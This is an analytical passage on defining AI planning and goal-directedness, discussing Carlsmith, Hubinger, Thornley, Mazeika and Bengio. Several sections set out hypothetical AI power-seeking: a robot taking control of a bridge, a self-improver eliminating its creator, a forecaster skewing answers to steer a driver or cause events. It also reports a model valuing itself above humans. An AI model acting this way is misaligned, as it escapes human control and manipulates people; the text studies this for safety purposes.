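For a single decision, let U(s, a) be how well action a is expected to serve the goal in situation s. The assumption that the system pursues the goal gives each action the probability

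P(a | s) = exp(β U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β U(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β represents how strongly the system favours better actions. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and when β is very large, the best action is almost certain. Among all patterns of behaviour that serve the goal equally well on average, this formula gives the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. That is where "maximum entropy" comes from.

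If n actions are available, random guessing gives each one a probability of 1/n. MEG is then

MEG = max over β of the average of log₂ [ n × P(a | s) ],

where the average is over the situations the system meets and the actions it actually takes. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose the goal is a short delivery time. On half of all mornings the bridge is certain to be open, and the bridge route takes 10 minutes. On the other half the bridge has a one-in-three chance of being shut, and the route takes 20 minutes on average. Route B always takes 15 minutes. The better route is therefore five minutes faster on average in both cases, but which route it is depends on the forecast.

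- The planning robot always chooses the faster route. A very large β predicts this with near certainty, so the robot scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit, the highest possible score with two actions.
- A less reliable robot chooses the faster route on 80% of each kind of morning. The best β gives the faster route a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits.
- The robot that stores "take A" is on the faster route half the time. No value of β predicts its choices better than guessing, so it scores 0.
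- A robot that picks its route at random also scores 0.

The result depends on the goal the evaluator has in mind. Any behaviour maximises some goal if the goal can refer to the behaviour itself. A twitching robot, for example, fully achieves the goal of twitching exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the evaluator measure goal-directedness only with respect to variables such as the delivery time, which exclude the system's own actions. The evaluator still has to choose these variables sensibly, since the robot that stores "take A" would score a full bit for the goal of crossing the bridge.

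They also prove that MEG has several desirable properties. It doesn't change if the evaluator measures time in seconds instead of minutes, and it is zero for anything the system can't influence. So far they have tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments.

A high score doesn't establish that a system plans. A robot that stores the two rules "when the bridge is certain to be open, take A" and "when it has a one-in-three chance of being shut, take B" behaves exactly like the planning robot on these mornings and also scores 1 bit. The two would behave differently if route B became ten minutes longer. On a morning with a one-in-three chance of closure, the planning robot would then take A, which would average 20 minutes, while the robot with two rules would still take B, which would take 25. MEG describes how well a goal fits what a system does in the situations measured, whereas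 the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues concerns what the system would do if its actions had different effects. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG to the internal states of neural networks, so that it takes more than behaviour into account.

### Producing a plan and acting on one

A system that writes plans presents a different problem, because even an excellent plan may not show why the system wrote it. Suppose someone asks a language model for a plan to open a bakery, and it recommends a cheap shop near a school, two part-time staff and a small range of cakes. Each recommendation makes sense because of its effect on the bakery. But the model's own action is to produce the text, and the outcomes of that action are whatever happens when people read it.

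In Carlsmith's terms, planning would drive the model's behaviour if the model predicted the consequences of writing different texts and wrote the one whose consequences it ranked highest. It might instead write the business plan because the text follows the usual pattern of good business plans. The plan would then contain reasoning about consequences, but the model would not have chosen the text by predicting the consequences of writing it.

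An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by changing the effects of the text. If told that a bank will read only the first page, a model that is planning how to get the bakery a loan would move the strongest figures there. This would not be conclusive, because human writers do the same, and a model that has learned to write like them might copy the adjustment without predicting anything about the bank.

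A program that writes plans without choosing them for their outcomes can also be part of a planner. If a second program predicts how much money each plan would make, and a third carries out the most profitable one, the three programs together select and execute plans for their outcomes.

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith treats the capability to plan and *planning-driven behaviour* as separate conditions. He also requires *adequate execution coherence*, meaning that the system must then behave consistently enough to carry out the plan it has chosen. His example of failure is a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. A delivery robot would fail in the same way if it decided to charge overnight for a long trip but spent the night driving around for some other purpose. A system can still meet this condition if it changes its plan for a good reason. For example, a robot that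 turns back because it finds a bridge shut is still pursuing the same objective with better information.

These conditions are about whether a system acts on plans at all. For a system to seek power, Carlsmith adds, its search must also include a plan for gaining it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the essay, he observes that a person asked to get a coffee probably doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would immediately reject the idea if it came up. A burglar with no sense of guilt might never think of robbing a neighbour, but would happily do it if the idea came up. The person getting coffee doesn't consider a takeover partly because it is a bad plan, whereas the burglar has overlooked a profitable one. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to depend on a very capable AI system continuing to overlook plans as the burglar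 does.

Carlsmith treats caring about outcomes as a further condition, which concerns the system's motivations. A planner's criteria may include more than results. For example, a robot might reject every route across private land, however much time it would save. For power to be useful as a means, the system must be motivated at least partly to bring something about, though it need not value that result for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that wants only to act in ways an ideal judge would approve of. If the judge would approve of its bringing about a certain result, the system has a reason to pursue that result, and power may help.

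### When "planning" is too weak for the prediction

Separating these conditions helps address the objection that a system might plan only in a sense too weak to support predictions about power-seeking. Carlsmith credits Rohin Shah with emphasising objections of this kind.

Suppose engineers install a language model in the planning robot to answer customers' questions. The robot now contains accurate information about the room that controls when the bridge shuts, including how someone might get into it. It also plans, and would pass the tests with the locked door and the drone. But the part that plans considers only routes on the map, and the part with the information about the control room only answers questions. So although the robot plans and understands the advantages of controlling the bridge, it doesn't follow that it will try to take the bridge over.

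Carlsmith replies by relying on the stronger sense that he built into his definitions. This robot lacks strategic awareness because it doesn't use what it knows about the control room when it plans. The reply protects the argument from this counterexample, but it makes the definition harder to apply. A definition that guarantees more about behaviour in new situations requires more evidence that a real system meets it, in this case evidence that the system's planning extends to the kind of situation in question. The robot's success with locked doors and drones is good evidence about how it will respond to other changes that affect its deliveries, but much weaker evidence about whether it would ever consider breaking into a building.

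Carlsmith's version of the argument that leaves out planning avoids the ambiguity, but he points out a weakness. If training rewarded a system for achieving some result and also penalised every visible attempt to gain power, its record would give less reason to expect power-seeking in a new situation. Predicting its behaviour there would require knowing how far the effects of those penalties extend, which is about as hard as knowing what kind of planner the training has produced.

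Knowing that a system plans in the strong sense isn't enough to predict what it will do. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that some of his previous work left the connection between goals and power too vague. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. If she succeeds, she has to leave the country and live under a false name, and if she fails, she may go to prison. She may also like her job and dislike stealing. She can plan, and the money would be useful to her, but whether she tries to steal it depends on how she weighs the theft and its possible outcomes against staying in her job.

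### Does it matter what happens inside?

The "close enough" standard resembles a position held by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes him as saying that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm and believes that it is cold predicts hardly anything that we couldn't predict from its wiring. The stance is more useful for people, because it is much harder to predict from a person's nerve cells that they will be at the airport on Friday.

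Critics object that this makes agency depend on the observer, and that predicting a system's behavior successfully doesn't show whether it really plans. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence. He imagined a machine that could hold any conversation of a limited length because its programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything that anyone might say. Block argued that the machine would seem intelligent but have no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up replies. A robot that looks up every move in a complete table of a planner's decisions would act just as the planner does, which raises the same question about whether it really plans.

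List takes a position in between. He thinks that agency is real and doesn't depend on an interpreter, but he treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence for it, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The evidence is strongest when no other kind of explanation works as well. He also denies that describing a system's low-level workings shows that it isn't an agent. We can describe a person as a collection of cells and still be right to explain how they vote by what they want.

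List's account of control treats a mental state as the cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would also have acted in similar circumstances with it. An engineer could test a robot's world model this way by erasing a bridge from its map, and its objective by changing the weight it gives to speed, checking in each case whether its route changes.

Carlsmith is closer to Dennett, since he cares about differences inside a system only if they affect predictions. His later condition that planning must drive behaviour fits this view because the process that produces an action, which Dennett's critics care about, also matters for prediction. A robot with two stored rules and a robot that compares routes can behave identically as long as they receive only two forecasts and the roads stay the same. An engineer who inspects them and finds two rules in one and a map in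 the other can predict which will cope when route B gets longer.

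## Not required: an explicit objective function or utility maximisation

Some researchers have preferred a definition that depends only on a system's internal workings. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. An *objective function* is a rule that gives each option a number. The planning delivery robot has one if one line of its program calculates the average minutes for each route and another picks the lowest figure.

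Whether something is an optimiser in this sense depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, although the person who compared possible designs for it was. The procedure that trains a neural network is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that do well at the task. The trained network usually isn't, but training could produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and point out that its objective may differ from the training objective.

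Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to reach the doors in a maze, where every door happens to be red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, a program that looks for red things would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its own objective in unfamiliar surroundings, because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective.

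### Why Carlsmith drops the explicit function

Carlsmith says he left out the explicit objective function partly in response to this definition and the debate that followed it. His model of planning is a person arranging a trip. Hubinger and colleagues count people as optimisers and write of an objective function stored in the human brain. But it is unclear whether people meet this requirement if it is taken literally, since nobody has found a part of the brain that scores each itinerary. Carlsmith only needs to be able to predict what the traveller will do from her aims and beliefs, so he has no reason to adopt a condition that might exclude her.

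In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that optimisation was notoriously hard to define and called the 2019 definition very mechanistic. The 2019 paper assumes that internal search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but a footnote adds that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

A planner can also apply several criteria without combining them into a single function. Suppose the delivery robot rejects any route that crosses private land or would leave its battery below 20%, then takes the fastest remaining route by day and the quietest after dark. It never gives a route an overall score, but it still predicts where each route leads and chooses on that basis. An engineer could write one function, with the time of day as an input, that produced the same choices. That function would describe the robot's behaviour, but the robot doesn't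 use it to choose a route.

Carlsmith's definition allows for objectives like these, but shifts in them affect what one can predict. The robot may plan equally well by day and by night, but at dusk it may abandon a project that it began for the sake of speed that afternoon. There is therefore less reason to expect it to complete a long project, such as gaining control of the bridge.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also allows for unstated aims in its definition of an AI system, which covers machines with "explicit or implicit objectives". But that definition is meant for policy and includes many systems that are not planners, such as spam filters.

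### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objects that Hubinger and colleagues cover only one kind of optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries many options and keeps the best. In *control*, it has to steer a single course of events as it unfolds. Demski agrees that bottle caps are not a concern, but points out that excluding control also excludes some much more powerful optimisers.

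A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile, Demski's example of control, keeps turning towards more heat and gets only one flight. Someone with a device that could teleport them anywhere and back could instead use selection, visiting one place after another until they found the target.

A planner both steers and compares options. A delivery robot that makes only one trip each morning can only steer while on the road, but its map lets it try every route without driving. A missile that simply turns towards heat has no such model and is not a planner. Learned controllers are harder to classify when they respond sensibly to distant consequences without explicitly listing and comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues would exclude these controllers, while Carlsmith would include any whose behaviour was close enough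 to a planner's.

This flexibility can make the robot's objective harder to identify. If the objective is a line in its program, an engineer can read it, change it, and work out what the robot will do on roads it has never used. Otherwise, the engineer may have to infer the objective from the robot's behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that this is impossible without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model. A robot that takes route B might be choosing the fastest route given a model in which the bridge is shut, or the most predictable route given a model in which the bridge is usually open. Observing the robot under a different forecast or delivery deadline would rule out some of these pairings, but not all.

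### What expected utility means

Instead of an explicit function, one might require that a planner act as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent does this if each outcome can be assigned a number, its *utility*, such that the agent always chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

The robot that minimises its average delivery time fits this description if the utility of a trip is minus the number of minutes it takes. A trip that takes 13 minutes on average then has an expected utility of −13, which is higher than the −15 of a 15-minute trip.

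The agent doesn't have to calculate these numbers itself. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that suitable utilities exist whenever an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms about *lotteries*, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
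- *Continuity*: small changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it still prefers X to Y when X comes with a small enough chance of getting Z instead.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does so after someone mixes both of them with the same chance of Z.

For an agent that satisfies all four, there is a function u such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

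Σ L(ω) u(ω) > Σ M(ω) u(ω).

Here ω is an outcome, L(ω) is its probability under L, and the sums run over all outcomes. An agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function.

### Why maximisation is too weak a test

The theorem leaves open what counts as an outcome, and with enough freedom on this point anything maximises utility. Rohin Shah explained why in 2018. Take any policy, and let an outcome be a complete history of what a system observes and does. Define

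U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy picks at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy is certain to get a utility of 1, and no system can get more. So the policy maximises expected utility, whatever the policy is.

This applies even to the randomly twitching robot, which Carlsmith does not count as a planner. If its twitches depend on a random number generator, one can treat the generator's output as something the robot observes. Its policy then assigns a particular twitch to each number, and the robot always scores 1. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about objectives inferred from behaviour, since a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

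A utility function of this kind is useless for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing everything the system would do. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that being a maximiser doesn't make something goal-directed. But it argues that if modelling a system as a maximiser is a good idea, the system's behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to whoever models it. This is close to Carlsmith's standard. The argument depends on whether the model is useful, though, not on whether a utility function exists.

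One can also block the trick by making utility depend only on results such as delivery time and cost, a restriction like the one in MacDermott and colleagues' measure. But this adds an assumption about the system's preferences, and the theorem gives no reason to make it.

### A planner that does not maximise expected utility

Once utility can depend only on results, some planners also fail the test. Suppose the delivery robot considers only plans with at least a 90% chance of delivering the parcel by noon, and picks the cheapest. It has the following options, including two that involve a coin toss.

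| Plan | Chance of arriving by noon | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $2 |
| B | 100% | $10 |
| C | 85% | $2 |
| Half A, half C | 87.5% | $2 |
| Half B, half C | 92.5% | $6 |

Both A and B are reliable enough, so the robot picks A, which is cheaper. Suppose the depot tosses a coin after the robot has chosen. If it lands heads, the robot carries out its chosen plan, and if tails, it has to use plan C. Choosing A then gives only an 87.5% chance of success, while choosing B gives 92.5%. Only B meets the standard, so the robot switches to B.

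This violates independence, because the coin adds the same chance of C to both options. If u(A) is the expected utility of plan A, and so on, then the robot's first choice requires u(A) to be greater than u(B). But in that case

½ u(A) + ½ u(C) > ½ u(B) + ½ u(C),

so a maximiser would still choose A after learning about the coin. No assignment of utilities to deliveries and costs fits both of the robot's choices.

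The robot also violates continuity. It prefers A to B and B to C. But if choosing A carries even a 1% chance of having to use C instead, the chance of success falls to 89.95% and the robot switches to B.

This is still clearly planning. The robot predicts each plan's reliability and cost, compares the plans and acts on the result. If plan B's cost fell to $1, the robot would choose B. People plan the same way when they decide how much risk of missing a flight they can accept and then look for the cheapest way to the airport within that limit.

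A real planner in a complicated world also can't be expected to maximise strictly. Levine notes that the standard theory assumes unlimited computing power, because the agent has to update its beliefs exactly and choose among exponentially many possible courses of events.

### Do coherence arguments push agents towards maximising?

Even if planners don't have to maximise utility, the most capable ones might end up doing so. The usual reason given is that other agents can exploit inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for the original apple, leaving it three pennies poorer. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that look like maximisers. He gives reinforcement learning as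 a second reason, although a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as a goal.

A trader could exploit the robot with the 90% standard too. Suppose it has chosen plan A and then learns about the coin. It pays $1 to switch to B, the only choice that now meets its standard. If the coin lands heads, plan C is ruled out, so A is good enough again and costs $8 less than B. The robot pays another $1 to switch back, which leaves it with its original plan and $2 poorer. If the coin lands tails, it has to use plan C, as it would have anyway, and has wasted $1.

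Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. This one depends on the robot's failure to look ahead. If it had foreseen that it would switch back to A, it would have realised that paying for B would not improve its chances. It could also have paid for B and then kept to that choice.

*There Are No Coherence Theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) disputes a common claim in writing on AI safety that certain theorems show an agent must be representable as an expected utility maximiser or else be liable to pursue *dominated strategies*. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them establishes the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. Other results show how a bookmaker can exploit inconsistent beliefs, but they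 put no limits on preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

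This seems to make her exploitable, but Thornley points out that her preferences never require her to make the trades that would leave her worse off. Starting with the egg and a dollar, she is willing to trade both for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar worse off. But she can refuse anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, she will not accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album.

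He argues that this rule protects her from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never makes her act against a preference. His argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades she will face, and that she can work out what she would do later. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

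In the discussion of *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, one critic complained that the same reasoning would let someone deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, since people can dispute their assumptions too. Thornley replied that he was using earlier writers' idea of a coherence theorem, and that no theorem fits it. *Let's look for coherence theorems* supports him on this point. It restates the coherence claim precisely in terms of strategies in games, proves it false in general, and discusses variations that might be true.

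Thornley's argument doesn't show that trained systems will follow his rule. Training tends to eliminate behaviour that wastes resources by going in circles, but either a complete ranking of outcomes or a rule like Thornley's would prevent this. The pressure to avoid exploitation therefore doesn't favour maximisers over every other kind of agent.

A separate dispute is whether more coherent agents would be more goal-directed. Shah's construction shows that coherence alone doesn't guarantee this. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still give some reason to expect advanced AI to become more goal-directed. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, likewise accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but thinks agents are likely to become more goal-directed as they become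 more coherent.

This is plausible for an agent that already cares about results. If a robot's objective is to deliver parcels but it keeps switching between two roads, making its preferences consistent will help it deliver more parcels. It is much less plausible for the twitching robot, which has no preferences about results to make consistent. Anyone making the argument needs another reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, such as that people find such systems useful and train them accordingly. Carlsmith's definition already includes caring about outcomes, because a planner chooses at least partly by them. The dispute is relevant to how consistent capable planners are likely to be.

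### Fitting utility functions to language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistent the preferences of 23 existing language models are, 18 of them open-source and five proprietary. It used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each trial, a model saw two descriptions, was asked which state it would prefer, and had to answer with only "A" or "B".

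Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each description. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, using earlier answers to decide which pairs would be most informative.

They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their statistical model treats the utility of each outcome x as varying randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is then

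P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the two averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict its answers, the closer its preferences are to a single ranking.

Larger models had more definite preferences and gave more consistent answers when the order of the options changed. They were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random within each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems "in a meaningful sense", some of them disturbing. In some cases, for example, a model valued itself above humans. They also changed a model's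 utilities to match those of a citizen assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change in utilities carried over to new scenarios.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) discusses these results alongside other tests of whether language models choose rationally. In one study, each generation of models departed less from rational choice than the one before. In another, models failed to apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, but did much better after training on the predictions of a program that followed it. *Revealed Rationality* concludes that violations remain and that coherence alone does not settle whether a model chooses rationally.

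The design also limits what the choices can show about the axioms. A model that always answered "A" would choose every description half the time, so it would appear indifferent among all 500 outcomes when it was responding only to the position of the options. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes also satisfies that axiom. A forced choice also doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make one option slightly better, for example by adding a dollar to the egg, and see whether the model's choice became definite.

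A consistent ranking is good evidence that a model's answers have a common source, since 500 unrelated habits would probably produce many more cycles. But that source could be the model's knowledge of what people generally consider better or worse. A model could have learned such a ranking from text and repeat it when asked, yet not use it when writing code or booking a flight. Researchers could test whether the ranking serves as an objective in planning by altering it and checking whether the model's plans change on tasks where nobody asks about its preferences.

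## Not required: self-modification, direct action or a single unified system

People who argue that advanced AI will maximise utility have often also pictured it rewriting itself. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to study and improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better for the rest of its existence. But if it accidentally changes its goals, it will act badly by its present standards for just as long, so it has reason to examine itself carefully before making changes.

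Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this. If they gave the robot an aversion to editing its own code, for example, it might build a separate program to do the modified computations. He also relied on the claim that an agent must behave like a maximiser of expected utility or be open to exploitation. He added that competitors only punish the inconsistencies they exploit, whereas a self-improving system could look for all its weaknesses in advance. Thornley's objection still applies, because a system can remove such weaknesses without becoming a maximiser.

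Carlsmith's definition doesn't require self-modification, direct action or a single unified system. In Omohundro's argument, a system rewrites itself because it predicts that doing so will serve its goals, so it must already be able to plan. Suppose the delivery robot could spend an hour improving its route-finding software and save two minutes on every later trip. If it expects to make 100 more trips, it gains a net 140 minutes. If it expects to make only 20, it loses 20 minutes and should leave the software alone. A robot that can't edit its software lacks this option, but it compares the bridge with route B in the same way.

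How a planner would use the option to modify itself depends on how it judges the results. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. For instance, the robot might be able to replace its objective with one that gives every trip full marks. This change would be excellent by the new objective but bad by average delivery time, because the altered robot would have no reason to hurry.

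Even a planner that could safely edit its own code might decline to make itself more capable. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable system would threaten the original much as it would threaten people. He imagines a paper-clip maker that builds a more powerful system and gives it a copy of the same objective. If that objective counts only the clips made by the system pursuing it, the new system has a reason to eliminate its creator as a rival for resources.

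Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk, and ensuring the improved version shares their goals. A system that can improve itself but can't yet see the risk may go ahead. If it sees the risk but can't control the result, it has reason to wait, and Salib considers this kind of order much more likely. He acknowledges that systems might race one another even if each would prefer to wait, but cites game theory research suggesting AI systems could cooperate more easily than people do.

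Omohundro and Salib disagree about what a capable planner would choose, but both assume that it would choose by predicting the results, so it counts as a planner whichever of them is right.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a different argument against the picture of advanced AI as a self-improving agent. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, which can speed up AI research without any one agent rewriting itself. Carlsmith points out that many of Drexler's arguments against the usefulness of agents are about agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals. Those arguments don't settle whether people will want a planner that has a limited task and never changes its own software.

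### Planning with fixed weights

A planner also doesn't need to learn while it is in use, though learning might improve its planning. Once engineers freeze a network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, the network always gives the same response to the same input, but it can still respond differently to different inputs. For example, the delivery robot can take the bridge when the forecast is 10% and route B when it is 30%, even if its map and its rule for comparing routes are both frozen.

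Some definitions of agency require a system to adapt, but it can do so without changing its parameters. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, requiring a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper describes a language model as adapting through context, because it uses the earlier part of a conversation without changing its parameters. A robotic gripper that adjusts its policy after failed grasps does change its parameters. People can go further and abandon one strategy for another.

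Learning matters more for how long a safety assessment stays valid. Carlsmith notes that a new ability can make new plans worth considering. If the delivery robot learns to open locked doors, for example, entering the control room becomes an option. He thinks such changes are easier to control when the weights stay fixed, although people may want systems that learn on the job and remember earlier events. Even with fixed weights, new information in a system's input can give it new options, as it would if someone sent the robot the code for the control-room door.

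### Systems that only answer questions

Carlsmith's definition also doesn't require robot arms, an internet connection or any other particular means of acting. Producing an answer is an action, and a system can choose an answer for its consequences.

The delivery company could replace its robot with a human driver who checks an office program each morning for the chance that the bridge is shut. The driver dislikes route B and takes it only if the program's answer is above 50%. One morning the true chance is 30%, so the bridge route would take 19 minutes on average and route B would take 15. If the program ranks possible answers by accuracy, it outputs 30% and the driver takes the bridge. If it ranks them by the delivery time it predicts will follow, it outputs 60% and the driver takes route B. Both versions only answer questions, but the second is planning, using a world model that includes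 the driver.

A system can also plan before it answers. Carlsmith suggests that a sophisticated system might plan which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. The office program might have ten seconds to reply, enough time to check the traffic cameras or the weather, but not both. If it predicts how much each check would improve its forecast and picks the better one, it is planning how to use its own resources, even if it has no goal for what the driver does.

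This complicates a 2012 proposal for making AI safer. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could build *tool AI*, which works out what would achieve a goal and displays the result instead of acting on it. Google Maps is his standard example. It finds a fast route, but the driver decides whether to follow it.

By itself, a route finder like this is probably not a planner in Carlsmith's sense. It compares the results of actions the driver could take, not the results of displaying each route. But if engineers connect it to a car's steering, the combined system chooses its own actions based on their predicted outcomes.

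Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied to Karnofsky in 2016 that people would be under pressure to make this kind of connection. One reason is that people want things done for them. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Branwen says that people don't want good advice on how to drive somewhere, but to be there without driving. Another reason is that choosing well can help a system think and learn. For example, a system that plans which examples to study may learn faster than one that takes whatever it is given.

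Carlsmith largely agrees that planning is useful, but warns against assuming that a task needs planning because people plan when they do it. He thinks predictions of this kind have a poor record. When he wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the language models that wrote complex code did any high-level planning, though someone might have expected the task to require it. How far tools can replace planners is therefore partly an empirical question about each task.

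### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a powerful question-answerer designed to have no preferences about what follows from its answers. It has two main parts. A world model generates possible explanations of the available data and gives each a probability, favouring simple explanations that fit the data well. An inference machine uses those explanations to estimate how likely a possible answer to a question is to be true.

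Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions available to a system. Each comes in degrees. In their account, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control of it. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only actions would be to report probabilities.

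Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has no such preference if its training simply rewards accurate probabilities, but it does have one if its designers arbitrarily count mistakes about cats twice as heavily. Bengio and colleagues want a training objective with exactly one best answer to every question, so that a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have.

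A common way to reward accurate probabilities is to score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the true chance of closure is 30%, the office program's average score for reporting a probability q is

0.3 × ln q + 0.7 × ln(1 − q).

This is highest when q is 0.3, where it equals about −0.61. Reporting 60% to influence the driver lowers it to −0.79.

The score no longer rewards honest forecasts if the forecast affects the event. Suppose the bridge's operators close the bridge whenever the forecast is above 90%. If the program reports 95%, the bridge closes and the program scores ln 0.95, or about −0.05. This is much better than it could do by reporting 30%. A program trained on events that its own forecasts influence might therefore learn to cause closures, even though nobody gave it a preference for them.

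Bengio and colleagues recognise the danger of such self-fulfilling predictions. They propose keeping the training objective independent of interactions with the real world, and asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. In a world where the operators never see the forecast, 30% is again the best answer. They expect any real system to only approximate its ideal answers, so their plan includes managing the remaining errors.

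Someone could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what would achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of the system as a guard, which would estimate the chance that an answer leads to harm and withhold the answer if that chance is too high. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and other forms of social coordination.

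Carlsmith and Bengio's group agree that the version of the office program that outputs 60% plans and is goal-directed, since it prefers some outcomes to others. They disagree about the effect of limiting its actions, for example by letting it answer only "yes" or "no". Bengio's group would consider the limited program less agentic, while Carlsmith would consider it the same planner with fewer options. He discusses such limits separately, as ways of controlling a system's circumstances.

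If engineers call a program non-agentic because it has no internet access, they may not think to test it again when they connect it. A description based on how the program chooses its answers would still apply once it was connected. But affordances affect how much harm a system can do, and they are often easier to check than its reasoning. Bengio and colleagues warn that even an isolated system can act through the people who operate it, which is one reason they don't rely on limited affordances alone.

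### A planner made of parts that do not plan

The human driver and the office program already form a system in which one part predicts and another acts. Carlsmith gives a fuller example, in which a company automates the long-term strategy its chief executive normally sets. One program predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will lead to high earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

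Suppose a delivery company uses these programs and adopts the most profitable plan that the panel is at least 80% likely to approve. The programs produce the following figures.

| Plan | Predicted earnings | Predicted chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Open a second depot | $2 million | 90% |
| Raise prices | $1 million | 95% |
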